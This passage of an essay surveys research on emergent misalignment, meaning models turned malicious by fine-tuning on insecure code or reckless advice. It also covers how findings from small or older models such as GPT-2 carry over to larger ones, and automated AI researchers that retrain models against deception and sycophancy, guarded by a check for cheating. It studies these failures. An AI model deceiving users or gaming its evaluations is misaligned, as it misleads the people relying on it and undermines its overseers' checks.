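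Training on reckless medical advice, by contrast, made all 12 models misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also found the effect in every model and subject tested, in 17 to 35 per cent of answers. The effect is therefore widespread, but insecure code, which first drew attention to it, produces it much less reliably. Medical advice is also a less surprising cause, because training a model to endanger patients already teaches it something about harming people, which training it to write careless code does not obviously do.

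Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment usually appeared late in training. One model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps and was still behaving normally. In five of the seven cases where code had caused misalignment, stopping early avoided it, and the model still learned at least 90 per cent of the task.

The reported rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. In the original study, the rate was 20 per cent on eight questions the group picked for their interesting answers, and 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the rate also changes with the AI model that grades the answers, and that a damaged model can be mistaken for a malicious one. They tested eight open models on about 3,200 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, and found that models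 with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in what they did wrong. Two groups may therefore report the same rate without having reproduced the same behaviour.

### Which findings held in other models

Some structures found in small networks also appear in larger ones. Induction heads, for example, appear in two-layer networks, GPT-2 and larger models, although it is harder to show how much they matter in large models. The circuit for choosing a name carried over less exactly. In a preliminary study of GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Redwood's group found that a few heads again had most of the direct influence on the answer, but not all of them attended to the names. Curt Tigges and his colleagues reported in 2024 that models from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights used much the same procedure for this task, even when different heads carried it out. Researchers who know the circuit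 in one model therefore know what to look for in another, but they still have to check whether it is there.

Emergent misalignment also occurs in newer models. Li and colleagues, for example, found it in Qwen3.5-27B, which came out well after the first report. One favoured explanation held up less well. In 2025 Anna Soligo and her colleagues had compared models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice and found that misalignment corresponded to nearly the same direction in each model's internal activity. If this were true of all such models, researchers could perhaps remove that direction from any misaligned model.

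Li's group tested this with a wider range of training data. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated:

| Training data compared, in the model Olmo-3.1-32B | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |

Removing the direction found with insecure code from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned. The explanation therefore held for similar sets of advice but failed for insecure code, where this research began.

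The group proposes a simpler explanation. Before fine-tuning, they used the model's internal activity to measure how close each test question was to the training examples. The closer a question was, the more malicious the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. They also argue that the model doesn't just switch to an evil character, because models told to play one didn't show this pattern. This conflicts with the usual interpretation of the "toxic persona" feature, though the two groups studied different models, and no explanation seems as well established as the phenomenon itself.

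### Methods found by automated researchers

A practical method may transfer more easily than an explanation, since it only has to work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study Anthropic published in August 2026, tested this for ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, invented facts and agreeing with users' mistakes. For each one, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model so that it behaved better:

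1. The agents read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, and each proposed a method.
2. Another AI system checked the code for cheating, such as copying answers from a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it on several tests.
4. The agents shared the results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The agents produced 1,601 methods in all. For every kind of behaviour, the best method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The agents' methods also beat ideas from experienced human researchers on all seven problems where the two were compared, but the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

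The 4.7-fold gap in size that the methods crossed is smaller than the gap within GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion weights, 12 times as many as the smallest. GPT-3 has 175 billion, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2. A new generation also brings new training data and training methods. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

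The models also became somewhat worse at following instructions in all ten cases, and the check for lost abilities was too coarse to rule out a drop of around 10 percentage points.

The study also experimented on a more advanced model. Claude Sonnet 5 looked for ways to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and raised its score on a set of behavioural tests to 65 per cent. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes AI systems can help align their successors. But Sonnet developed the training data by testing it on the same model, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether lessons from an old model will hold in a new one.

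### Have returns started to fall?

Researchers can't learn about a behaviour from an old model that never had it. Amodei's comparison of early models to bacteria makes this point, and some of the evidence supports him. Training on insecure code had almost no effect on the smallest models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, so researchers who worked only with GPT-2 small would probably have missed the form of emergent misalignment that Betley's group found. Once researchers knew about it, they could look for smaller models that showed it. In 2025 Edward Turner and his colleagues produced it by training a model of only half a billion weights on harmful advice.

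The automated researchers faced the same limit, because Chen's group chose only problems that their small models already had measurably. They warn that some failures may be too minor in weaker models for anyone to have built a test for them, but become dangerous in stronger ones.

Other results suggest that some of the early discoveries were less solid than they looked. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that when they trained two sparse autoencoders on the same model with different random seeds, only about 30 per cent of the features matched. Some features may reflect the tool more than the model, as some results from the yeast deletion collection did. The same year, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind found that a simpler method detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders. OpenAI published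 its "toxic persona" result a few months later, so the tool was still useful for some questions.

These failures aren't the same as diminishing returns, because a group that overturns a popular explanation has learned something. Li's group did so with models that anyone can download. To measure the yield, somebody would have to date the first report of each finding about GPT-2 and divide the number of findings by the number of people studying it, as Tantoso's group tried to do for genes. The findings described here can't replace such a count, because they are the ones that attracted attention and the effort behind them is unknown.

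They do show how long it took to find things that had been there to find from the start:

| Finding | Model | Time after release | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit for choosing a name | GPT-2 | Nearly 4 years | A new technique, and parts known from smaller networks |
| Odd tokens | GPT-2 | 4 years | An accident during other work |
| Emergent misalignment | GPT-4o | 9 months | An accident during fine-tuning |
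| "Toxic persona" feature | GPT-4o | 13 months | A recent technique and a new puzzle |

The two discoveries about GPT-2 show that an interesting result can go unnoticed in a published model for years. But these cases are too few to estimate how many more remain.

Newer models also kept coming out, which makes it harder to judge what would happen in a pause. They drew researchers away from GPT-2, much as worms and flies drew people away from *E. coli*, so GPT-2's record may understate how much researchers can learn from a frozen model. But newer models also helped researchers study the older ones. Claude Opus 4.8 ran the experiments on Chen's small models, and GPT-5.4 graded the answers in Li's study. In a pause, researchers would keep the assistants they already had but get no better ones.

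Seven years is also early in the life of a model organism. In 1917, seven years after Morgan found his white-eyed fly, his group was still mapping mutants. Nobody could have predicted from that record that the fly would lose its central place in genetics by the middle of the century and later recover.
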